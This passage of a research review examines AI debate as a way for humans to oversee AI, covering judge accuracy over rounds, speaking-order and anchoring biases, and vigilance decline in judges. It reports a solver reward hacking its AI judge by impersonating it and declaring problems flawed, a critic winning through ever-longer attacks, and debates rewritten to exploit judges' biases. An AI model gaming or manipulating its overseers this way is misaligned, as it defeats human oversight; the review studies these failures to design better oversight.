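A judge who hasn't read a story rarely has an opinion about it, but Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological topics on which people could already hold mistaken views. On supersonic flight, for example, judges had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. They recruited judges so that about half in each condition began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn.

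The share of people with the right answer rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent afterwards (p = 0.028), consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers among 92 people. The experiment had 507 participants across all five conditions. In consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, well within chance. Another group answered a question about a related subtopic after the debate and was right 58.4 per cent of the time, not significantly above chance.

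Each person judged only one debate, so tiredness from earlier debates can't have affected these results. The researchers asked for answers only before and after the debate, so the results don't show which turn changed people's minds. Most of the effect may have come from the first 200 words or from the last 200.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also studied people with existing beliefs, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Carro and colleagues report that debate improved their judges' accuracy by more than in that study, though from a lower starting point. They say that, unlike the earlier study, they limited each person to one debate to stop one debate from influencing the next. If people judge several debates each, researchers can look for a decline from one debate to the next, but they have to separate the effects of tiredness from those of practice and of anything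 a judge learned in an earlier debate.

### Adding judges or discussion

A designer with more judging time available could add judges instead of rounds. Khan and colleagues tried this by pooling up to six judgements on the same question. With votes weighted by confidence, pooling raised accuracy in debate from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. They don't know how much of this gain came from cancelling out judges' mistakes and how much from cancelling out weak arguments by the honest debater.

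Carro and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined their participants' answers into group decisions. Simple voting went from 43.1 per cent correct before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it, and voting weighted by confidence went from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both gains were significant. The team calculated these votes from answers it had already collected, so they required no extra judging.

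Discussing the debate was less useful. In one condition, two to four people discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. When a person discussed the debate with two AI models over three short turns, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but the change was not significant. These comparisons are the closest Carro and colleagues came to measuring what a further stage adds for the same people. However, the discussions differed from another round of debate because the judges heard from one another or from other models, and the original debaters could not introduce new evidence.

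Six people reading three rounds each spend about as much time in total as one person reading eighteen. Khan and colleagues provide evidence that having six people read three rounds each works, at least for questions about short stories, but they did not test having one person read eighteen.

### What happens when an AI judges more rounds

Researchers can run the same debate at many lengths with AI judges at little cost. Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds on 400 questions. The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, became significantly less accurate after the second round. GPT-4-Turbo remained accurate but did not benefit from the extra rounds, and AI judges generally did best after one or two. In consultancy, by contrast, accuracy rose with more rounds. The researchers suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge less inclined to go along with it.

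They offer a tentative explanation for the debate results. The debater with the right answer often chose poor quotations or repeated old ones, so the other side may have become more persuasive with every round. In the same paper, however, a model rated 16 candidate arguments for persuasiveness before each turn, and its ratings fell from round to round for arguments supporting the wrong answer and rose for those supporting the right one. The model compared each candidate with a stock reply rather than the real opponent's latest argument, which may account for the difference.

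Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether rebuttals add anything when the judge can see the whole problem. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, debate worked significantly better than consultancy. Removing the rebuttals in those three pairings left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged, because the critic's first message had supplied nearly everything the judge could use, such as an input that would make the program fail. In the other two pairings, debate did not help, with or without rebuttals.

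Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied extra turns during training, where an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. A model solved mathematics problems, a critic attacked the solution, and in some runs the solver could reply. With the standard judge, the reply did not help. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. With the weakened judge, the reply helped, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no reply.

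An extra turn helped the weaker judge in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, while extra rounds harmed the weaker judge in the one by Khan and colleagues. The two set-ups have little in common. Kenton and colleagues added one reply, trained the debaters and used problems that the judge could see in full. Khan and colleagues used up to six rounds, untrained debaters and a story hidden from the judge. Even for AI judges, no known number of rounds suits every task.

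The length of each turn mattered too. Without a word limit, the critic in the training experiments wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

### Why this is not tiredness

A language model judge doesn't tire over a day of judging as a human does, because it carries nothing over from one case to the next unless someone includes the earlier case in its input. Its parameters don't change while it judges, and it would treat a given transcript the same way whether it was the first of the day or the ten-thousandth. If its accuracy falls as a transcript grows, the cause has to lie in the text. The model may handle long inputs badly, or the later rounds may contain weaker evidence and more effective tricks.

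Kenton and colleagues found that over the course of training without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In a person, this would look very much like flagging effort, but the researchers had frozen the judge model, so the change came from the solutions it was given. The solver had learned to use an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed and insert comments that impersonated the judge.

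Unlike a model, a person can carry tiredness from earlier cases into the next one, and a break may relieve it. Shortening the transcript or removing repeated quotations could help both, so the AI results are partly relevant to people. They are a reason to check whether later rounds contain anything new and whether the transcript has become too long to use.

Results from AI judges don't show at which round people would start to struggle. On the same kind of task, human judges in the Khan study were right 88 per cent of the time with debate, compared with 76 per cent for the best AI judge. People and models also respond to different arguments. Two weaker debaters that AI judges had ranked far apart produced very similar results with human judges.

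### How an experiment could isolate the effect of extra rounds

Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues did not randomly assign people to different numbers of rounds. Researchers could do this by taking finished six-round debates and randomly choosing whether each judge sees the first two rounds, the first four or all six. Easy and hard cases would be spread evenly over the three lengths. The debaters shouldn't know where the cut will fall, because a debater who expects six rounds may save good evidence for the fifth. Judges can't question the debaters in a finished debate, but Khan and colleagues' comparison suggests that this would reduce accuracy only slightly on questions about stories.

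That experiment would measure the effect of length, including any tiredness that builds up during the case. To separate tiredness from the other effects of length, the researchers would also have to randomize whether a judge reads the six rounds in one sitting or with breaks, and record the minutes spent reading.

Single cases in the existing experiments may have been too short to tire anyone. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements and put the judging time at more than a thousand hours, or a little over nine minutes per judgement. Hour-long cases would go well beyond the conditions of these studies.

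The table lists the length rules and results for human judges. The accuracy figures cannot be compared between studies because the questions and the judges' prior knowledge differed.

| Study and format | Judges | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, debate | Could skim the story for 90 seconds | One or two turns, fixed | No significant gain from debate |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | 19 participants, many cases over months | Judge stops; average 2.7 rounds | 84% |
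| Michael and colleagues, human consultancy | Same group | Judge stops; average 4.0 rounds | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debate | 21 people, about 45 cases each over four weeks, all formats together | Three rounds; up to 150 words per argument | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI consultancy | Same group | Three rounds; up to 300 words per argument | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues, AI debate | One case each | Three turns per debater; up to 100 words each | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |
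| Carro and colleagues, AI consultancy | One case each | Three rounds | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

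## Keeping early rounds from fixing the verdict

Two rested judges can read the same arguments with the same care and still disagree because one read Alice's case first and the other read Bob's first. Psychologists call the effect primacy when the earliest evidence influences the final judgement most, and recency when the latest evidence does. Anchoring, the pull of an early value or claim on later judgements, is one source of primacy. Breaks and shorter transcripts do not rule out these effects, because a judge must read even two statements in some order.

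### Six turns about a missing necklace

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Over six turns, each AI set the scene, argued its case and then rebutted the other's. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The culprit is a guest whose pointed heels leave dents in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets.

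The reading timers in the experiment imply debates of about 600 to 830 words, which take a few minutes to read. Each judge judged only one debate besides a short practice debate, so tiredness from judging is unlikely to explain the results.

In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a bias, using anchoring, jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. Across all four techniques combined, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Verdicts moved towards that side whether it was accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect. The researchers had kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the figure applies only to manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge.

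The estimated effect of anchoring alone was 9.2 points. Only 74 people judged those debates, and the interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so the effect was not significant. The manipulation was also more specific than speaking first. The debater presented one interpretation as the natural starting point, then returned to it in the rebuttal and treated it as the position the opponent's evidence had to outweigh.

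Speaking order made a larger difference. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when that debater spoke second. In the debates without manipulation, the figures were 75 and 32 per cent. The first speaker won 51 of those 72 debates.

Liu and colleagues used only four stories. The culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of them and always second in the other two, so the gap between 63 and 41 per cent may partly reflect differences in how hard the stories were, rather than speaking order alone.

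The second pair does not look harder on two other measures in the paper. Readers of the full stories on a mystery website identified the culprit by net margins of 1,149 and 298 votes in the first pair, and 395 and 1,005 in the second. The six AI judges, reading the unmanipulated debates, were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second. This makes a real order effect more plausible, although the website's readers saw no debate and AI judges may weigh arguments differently from people. Showing the same debates in the reverse order would settle the question. This should be possible with the same texts, because the debaters wrote their first arguments independently and each rebuttal answers an argument from an earlier stage.

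### A formula for changing one's mind

Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, describes how order can affect a judgement. A person starts from their current belief and adjusts it for each new item of evidence. When each item counts for or against a claim, the rule is:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ · sₖ

Sₖ₋₁ is the belief before item k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sₖ is the belief after it. The strength of the item, sₖ, runs from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for). The weight wₖ depends on how far the belief can still move:

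- For evidence in favour, wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁).
- For evidence against, wₖ = α · Sₖ₋₁.

The constants α and β lie between 0 and 1 and express how sensitive the person is to each kind of evidence. The more firmly someone believes a claim, the more a piece of bad news lowers the belief and the less a piece of good news raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect.

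Suppose a judge starts at 0.5 and gives all evidence full weight, so that α and β are both 1. One debater then offers evidence of strength +0.6 and the other offers evidence of −0.6.

| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The side that speaks second wins in both rows, even though two equally strong and opposite items should cancel out and leave the judge at 0.5. The second item has more effect because the first has already moved the judge's belief in the opposite direction, which leaves more room for it to move back.

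The gap between the two rows is 0.36, which is the strength of the evidence squared. With evidence of strength 0.3, it would be 0.09. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found the same pattern in experiments, with stronger recency when the conflicting items were further apart in value. When all the evidence points the same way, the order makes no difference. For example, items of +0.6 and +0.3 take the judge from 0.5 to 0.86 in either order.

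Longer debates don't remove the advantage of speaking last. If the two debaters keep offering evidence of equal strength, and the opponent of the claim always goes second, the judge's belief in the claim is 0.32 after one round and about 0.29 after two or three. A judge who started at 0.9 would also be at 0.29 after three rounds. When later evidence keeps its full weight, an early lead soon disappears, so the first rounds can fix the verdict only if something reduces that weight.

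### When the first speaker gains

Whether the model predicts primacy or recency depends on the length of the series, the complexity of the evidence, and whether people give a judgement after every item or only at the end. For conflicting evidence, the predictions are:

| Evidence | Judging after every item | Judging only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
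| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | A pull towards primacy | A pull towards primacy |

Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, explain the prediction for short, complex series. Combining many complicated items at the end takes a lot of memory, so people update their judgment as they go, even when nobody asks them to. In a long series, people become less sensitive to each new item, which favours the early ones.

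A debate has no obvious place in this table. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, judges decided at the end of a short series, and the first speaker did better. That result fits the model only if the debates count as simple. A 20-round technical dispute would be complex and long, so the model predicts a pull towards primacy, but it doesn't specify the round at which that pull begins.

Older research attributes primacy to falling attention. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* recounts that people tend to judge someone more favourably if they hear the person's good traits before the bad ones. If this happens because they pay less attention to the later trait words, making them attend to every word should remove the effect. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) lists experiments that did this by having people rate each word as it came, recall the words, or pronounce them,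 and all three methods replaced primacy with recency.

The formula shows how little attention a judge has to lose for this to happen. In the earlier example with +0.6 and −0.6, both orders end at 0.5 if the second item has 62.5 per cent of its full weight. At any lower weight, the first speaker wins. At 40 per cent, a judge who reads the supporting evidence first ends at 0.61, and one who reads it second ends at 0.39.

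Anchoring and fatigue could be connected through attention. The older experiments used lists of a few words that took only seconds, so the drop in attention they show is not fatigue from work. But if attention also declines over a working session, the same judge might favour the last speaker early in the session and the first speaker late in it. These experiments did not test that prediction. A protocol that records who spoke first and when the judge read each case would provide the data to check it.

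### Judges who already favour a side

Anchoring experiments in law mostly test how far a number mentioned early shifts a decision about an amount, such as a prison sentence or an award of damages, towards that number. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a 2021 meta-analysis of these experiments by Bystranowski and colleagues among the evidence that jurors and professional judges are susceptible to anchoring. They also cite an archival study with results consistent with anchoring outside the laboratory. A judge's credence is also a number, so a debater who opens by claiming to be 95 per cent certain might raise the first credence the judge enters. The legal experiments make this a reasonable worry, but choosing between two answers differs from setting an amount.

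An early opinion can also change how strong later evidence seems. An anchored judge may recognise a good objection but change their opinion too little, which the formula represents as a low weight wₖ. A judge with confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports an existing belief, misjudges the strength sₖ and thinks the objection is weak. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students played jurors and gave a tentative verdict before the final one. The tentative verdict affected the final verdict, as one would expect if people interpret new evidence in favour of the side they have already chosen.

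In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in AI oversight. They recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants entered a credence, saw GPT-4's answer and entered a second credence. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and entered a third. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75 per cent.

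After the research, participants were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But average accuracy was 74 per cent in one group and 73 per cent in the other, which had also received research questions written by GPT-4. Participants would have averaged 75 per cent by accepting the model's answer every time.

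Participants often took a failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the model. One reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and wrongly concluded that the AI must be correct. This reasoning is sound only if the search would probably have exposed a mistake. Suppose the model is right 75 per cent of the time, and research never turns up evidence against a correct answer. Finding nothing then justifies a credence of 86 per cent if research exposes half of all wrong answers, but only 77 per cent if it exposes one in ten. The research questions gave participants limited help in exposing mistakes. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

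In a debate, the opposing debater has a reason to find the contradicting evidence, but Recchia and colleagues did not test this. They warn that a judge who thinks they know which answer the model would give on its own starts out leaning towards it. A protocol can reduce this risk by not telling the judge which side the model favours. This is easy when the judge sees only two assigned positions, but much harder when the question is whether a widely trusted system is safe.

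### Swapping who speaks first

The simplest protection against order effects is to reverse the speaking order for half the judges. If Alice speaks first for one judge and Bob speaks first for another, neither benefits from the order on average. This matters most when verdicts are used to train a model, because a fixed order would reward a debater for when it speaks as well as for its arguments. If each case has only one judge, choosing the order by coin flip balances it over many cases.

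Verdicts can be fair to the debaters and still be inaccurate. Suppose that Liu and colleagues' figures for unmanipulated debates reflect order alone, so that a judge is right 75 per cent of the time when the true side speaks first and 32 per cent when it speaks second. Averaged over both orders, accuracy is about 54 per cent. If two judges see opposite orders and decide independently, they agree in only 41 per cent of cases, and when they agree they are right 59 per cent of the time. The designer could at least tell from a disagreement that the order may be determining the verdicts, but would need a third judge or a further round to resolve it.

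Swapping also requires speeches that make sense in either order, as opening statements do if the debaters write them without seeing each other's. A reply doesn't make sense before the claim it answers, so if the debate has consecutive replies, the designer has to run a second debate with the roles reversed.

Alternating the first speaker within a single case takes less work, but it may not balance the debate, because the advantage moves to whoever speaks last. If Alice opens the first round and Bob opens the second, Alice also speaks last. With items of strength 0.6 and full weights, the formula then puts the judge at 0.65 for Alice after two rounds, compared with 0.29 if Bob had spoken second in both rounds.

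An interface can sometimes counteract primacy for a single reader. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes an experiment with two interfaces. One reordered documents to offset primacy and eliminated the order effect, while the other, designed to counter anchoring, did not. Reordering would suit the quotations and exhibits in a case better than the exchange itself, where the order of claim and reply affects the meaning.

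### Training judges to resist

The evidence for telling judges about these biases, instead of redesigning the debate, is weak. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, 30 per cent of the people who judged a manipulated debate correctly identified which side was using the technique. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Yet their verdicts were no more accurate (52 against 51 per cent), perhaps because they also discounted manipulative arguments for the right suspect. People who were familiar with the particular bias followed it as often as people who weren't.

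The 1993 order experiments found significant recency even after participants were trained. *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, by Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, found that the order of evidence also affected experienced tax professionals, while inexperienced ones responded to the client's preference instead.

Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide, as competitive debate does with scoring rubrics. They note that people who based their decision on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for others who gave reasons. But this advantage came mostly from the necklace story, where the heel marks identified the thief. In the story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. A checklist that favours one kind of evidence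 could therefore mislead judges in cases that depend on another kind.

### Recording credences and delaying the verdict

If judges record a credence before the first round and after every later one, the designer can see when they decided the case. Recchia and colleagues could separate the effect of seeing the model's answer from the effect of the research because they recorded a credence between the two. In a debate, these credences would show whether judges who lean towards Bob after the openings nearly always decide for him, even when Alice later produces the better evidence.

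Asking for interim judgements can change the verdict. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a murder case with four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Participants who gave a judgement after every item put the probability of guilt at an average of 67 per cent when the prosecution's evidence came last and 48 per cent when the defence's did. The order made no significant difference for participants who read each side's evidence as a set and gave only two judgements. It also made no significant difference in a second experiment, where people judged the first set item by item and the second all at once.

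Judging item by item can thus replace primacy with recency. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021), people heard from two speakers with opposite aims and responded after each piece of evidence. They also gave more weight to the second speaker. The danger of recency is greater if judges can stop right after changing sides.

The best time to ask for a credence is probably the end of a round, when both sides have spoken. In Qiao and Lagnado's item-by-item condition, each judgement followed evidence from only one side, which encourages the judge's credence to swing each time. A judge who weighs two equally strong speeches together has no reason to change their credence. This is an inference from the formula and the two-judgement condition, because neither experiment used rounds in which both sides spoke.

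Recording a credence may also commit the judge to it, as the tentative verdicts did in the mock-juror experiment. Qiao and Lagnado's participants chose between guilty and not guilty at every stage, and those who judged item by item still swung towards the latest evidence, so commitment was evidently too weak to prevent that. Even so, designers can give the judge less to defend by asking only for a probability until the last round.

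People differ in how strongly they react to the latest evidence. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, had participants estimate a probability after each of four signals. Only a quarter to a third of them showed order effects, but for those people the final estimate was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last. A designer could look for such judges with practice cases that present the same evidence in different orders, then assign at least one other judge to their cases.

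Sarnoff also found that most participants reacted less to a conflicting signal when they had built up their belief themselves than when they were given the same probability as a starting point. A new judge who takes over partway through a case with only the previous judge's credence may therefore be more open to a late objection. But that judge also won't know what the credence is based on, and may give the objection too much weight.

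Delaying the verdict until the last round prevents a judge from ending the debate too early, but the judge can still privately decide before then. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants could not enter a verdict until they had marked all six turns as read, yet the first speaker still appeared to have a large advantage.

A designer can test whether recording credences affects the verdict by randomly assigning some judges to enter a credence after every round and others to enter one only at the end, with the speaking order swapped for some judges in each group. If the first group sides with the last speaker more often, entering a credence every round is probably causing a recency effect. The designer could then ask for a single credence in most cases and keep the round-by-round credences in a small sample, to see when judges make up their minds.

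## Limiting continuous time on task

Recorded credences show when a judge decided, but not whether the judge was still reading carefully. Attention can fade within a single sitting, even in someone who has decided few cases that day. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s in people who watch for rare events. They call the decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. Most of their tasks were much simpler than judging a debate, so a designer needs to know what the studies measured before basing a time limit on them.

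### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines from the air missed more and more signals as their watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force with a laboratory task that he published in 1948. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second, as Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred steps, the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half hours with a half-hour break between them.

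People missed many more skips after the first 30 minutes, and their performance stayed low. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 per cent at first, then declined more gradually over the rest of the two hours. Those who took the break recovered fully.

Mackworth also tested whether encouragement helps. In one condition, people watched for two hours while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when it came. In another, he warned people beforehand to be on high alert when an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but the warning had no effect.

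Reviewers disagree about what the telephone call shows. Shalev describes it as a motivating message. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count it as an interruption, like the half-hour break, and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. The call both interrupted and encouraged people, so this condition can't separate the two effects. Either way, telling judges at the start of a session to stay alert is unlikely to replace a break.

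### Where the half hour comes from

*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into a watch, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. The chapter cites a 1974 article by Warren Teichner, who had described the underlying analysis in a 1972 report for the US Navy, *Predicting Human Performance III*. Later papers use the same figures, including *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* (Kamrud, Borghetti and colleagues, 2021).

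Teichner collected 37 studies in which people watched for one kind of simple visual signal. When he plotted the results together, he saw almost no relationship between detection and time. He suspected this was because the studies differed too much in how easy their signals were to detect at the outset, which few had measured properly. He therefore took the best score from the first 30 minutes of each study as its starting level, grouped studies with similar levels, drew a curve through each group by eye, and smoothed the curves into a single family. On these smoothed curves, detection fell by an average of 10 percentage points, with half of the loss occurring by 15 minutes and almost all of it by about 35.

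This evidence is a rough basis for a time limit. Scores vary by chance, so using the best early score as the baseline makes detection seem to decline even if it was steady. About half the studies had losses above 10 points. Losses were larger when people had to follow a moving pointer or watch flashing lights, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. He also concluded that no available study fully met his original standards.

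If the figures are right, the decline ends at roughly thirty-five minutes, though it is easy to misread that as the point when it begins. A judge who takes a first break then has already worked through most of the decline.

An average curve of attention over time may not describe any particular judge. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) notes that individual results rarely follow the smooth curve of a group average. How quickly attention declines also depends on the task. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond when one stays on the screen slightly longer than the rest. Detection in that task declines within three minutes.

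### Two ways to miss an error

A judge who misses more errors late in a sitting may have become worse at recognising them, or may want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities.

Each item an observer checks provides some evidence that it is a target, meaning something the observer should report. This evidence varies from item to item but is stronger on average for targets. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average for targets and the average for non-targets, in standard deviations. The observer reports a target when the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion, c, measured here from the midpoint between the two averages. A criterion of 0 is neutral, and a higher one is stricter. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of item, then:

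Hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

False-alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A hit is a target that the observer reports, and a false alarm is a non-target reported as a target.

Suppose a judge checks 500 steps of an AI's argument, of which ten are wrong. The judge starts with d′ = 2 and a neutral criterion. The other two rows show different ways for the hit rate to fall to 69 per cent:

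| Judge | d′ | c | Hits | False alarms | Errors caught, of 10 | Sound steps flagged, of 490 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 78 |
| Stricter criterion | 2 | 0.5 | 69% | 7% | 6.9 | 33 |
| Lower sensitivity | 1.5 | 0.25 | 69% | 16% | 6.9 | 78 |

The criterion in the last row is 0.25 even though the judge demands no more evidence than before. Errors now stand out less, so the midpoint between the two averages has fallen by 0.25 while the cut-off has not changed.

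A judge with a stricter criterion still sees that some steps look odd but lets more of them pass. The designer can recover the missed errors by asking the judge to flag anything doubtful, or to give each step a probability of being wrong instead of a yes or no. This works less well for a judge who has lost sensitivity. To catch 84 per cent of the errors again, that judge would have to flag 31 per cent of the sound steps, or about 151 of them. A break, a fresh judge or a clearer presentation of the steps would work better.

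The number of missed errors is the same in both cases, so a designer who wants to tell them apart must also count false alarms.

### Which of the two happens

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether time on task makes observers less sensitive or makes their criterion stricter. Klein and Feltmate recount that Broadbent and Gregory attributed the effect to a stricter criterion that year, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. In 1979, Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity falls only when items come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found losses of sensitivity across a much wider range of tasks. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and the great majority showed a decline.

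The main objection to these results is that a stricter criterion looks like lower sensitivity when false alarms are already rare. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that people in many vigilance experiments make almost no false alarms to begin with. The false alarm rate then has no room to fall, so only hits decline.

Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words all named everyday objects. For a second group, some named animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers included every word, sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from other words) seemed to fall in both groups. When they compared only the targets with the similar animals, sensitivity had not fallen, but people had adopted a stricter criterion for responding.

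Lapses, when an observer looks away or thinks about something else and reports nothing whatever appears, can also distort these measures. Suppose the judge in the table skips 18 per cent of the steps but reads the rest as well as at the start. The hit rate falls to 69 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 13 per cent. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.6 and a criterion of 0.3, as if the judge had become less sensitive and stricter, even though neither changed for the steps the judge read.

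Recent studies still disagree about whether sensitivity falls with time on task. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* reports a loss of sensitivity and a stricter criterion in 56 people who watched for images that stayed on the screen too long. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, cite a new study by McCarley and colleagues that found changes in the criterion, lapses and guessing, but not in sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think it is wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls.

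The evidence for a stricter criterion is therefore stronger than the evidence for lower sensitivity. If judges also shift to a stricter criterion, they could still have recognised some of the errors they miss late in a sitting. Asking them for a probability on every step would help with these errors and make it harder to skip steps unnoticed.

### Exhausted, bored or unwilling

Psychologists also disagree about why performance declines. Hemmerich and colleagues describe several explanations that would lead a designer to different remedies.

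According to resource theories, watching uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the person can restore it. This fits the finding that harder tasks often produce larger declines in performance, especially after sleep loss. According to other theories, the cause is monotony, which leads bored observers to respond without thinking or to think about something else. This fits studies in which people did better when the task was more varied or engaging. In one experiment, performance declined when the mental load was low or high but not when it was moderate, although later studies have not always replicated that result.

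A third group of theories concerns motivation. In the opportunity-cost account, people keep weighing the task's value against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about, perhaps without being aware of it. Their capacity stays the same, but they gradually devote less of it to the task. Lupiáñez and colleagues point to two studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance. They take this as evidence that people had not simply run out of capacity.

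That evidence doesn't settle the question. Hemmerich and colleagues also describe a theory in which the brain keeps some resources in reserve and releases them only when the task seems worth the effort. If so, a bonus could revive a judge whose ordinary resources were low. But rewards during a watch have helped only briefly.

Breaks would help under nearly all these explanations, and they can be short. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people watched a clock-like device and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Thirty seconds seems too short to restore an exhausted capacity, so this result fits boredom or drifting attention better.

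Mackworth found that giving people feedback on their performance could also reduce or remove the decrement. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute task in which some participants received regular feedback. Sensitivity fell in both groups between the first and last tenths of the task. Measured in standard deviations of people's individual changes, the average fall was 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. In oversight, a designer can give such feedback only on cases with known answers, such as planted errors.

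### Rare errors

Judges may miss rare errors from the start. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people looked at rows of six discs and reported any row where one disc was slightly larger. Such rows made up between 2 and 36 per cent of the total, and when they were more common, people found a larger proportion of them but also made more false alarms. As the task went on, people became more reluctant to report a larger disc, particularly when such rows were rare, but they did not become worse at telling the rows apart.

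An observer who expects targets to be rare can have good reason to report fewer of them. In the earlier example of 500 steps with ten errors, suppose a judge with d′ = 2 wants to make as few mistakes as possible and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. The best criterion is then ln(490/10)/2, or about 1.95. The judge would catch fewer than two of the ten errors and flag about one sound step, making nine mistakes. With a neutral criterion, the same judge would make 79 mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms.

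A judge who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore let most errors through. The neutral criterion does better than this strict one once missing an error is about 12 times as bad as flagging a sound step, and it is the best criterion when missing an error is 49 times as bad. Ratios like these are plausible when one missed flaw could be serious and a second look takes a minute, but the judge has to know about them. Paying judges for the share of steps they classify correctly would encourage them to miss errors.

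Expectations may also explain part of the decline over time. Many experiments begin with a short practice period in which targets are common. Observers then report too many targets at first, and fewer as they learn how rare targets are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 studies that strongly supported this explanation. A judge who practises on transcripts full of errors may adjust in the same way during real work.

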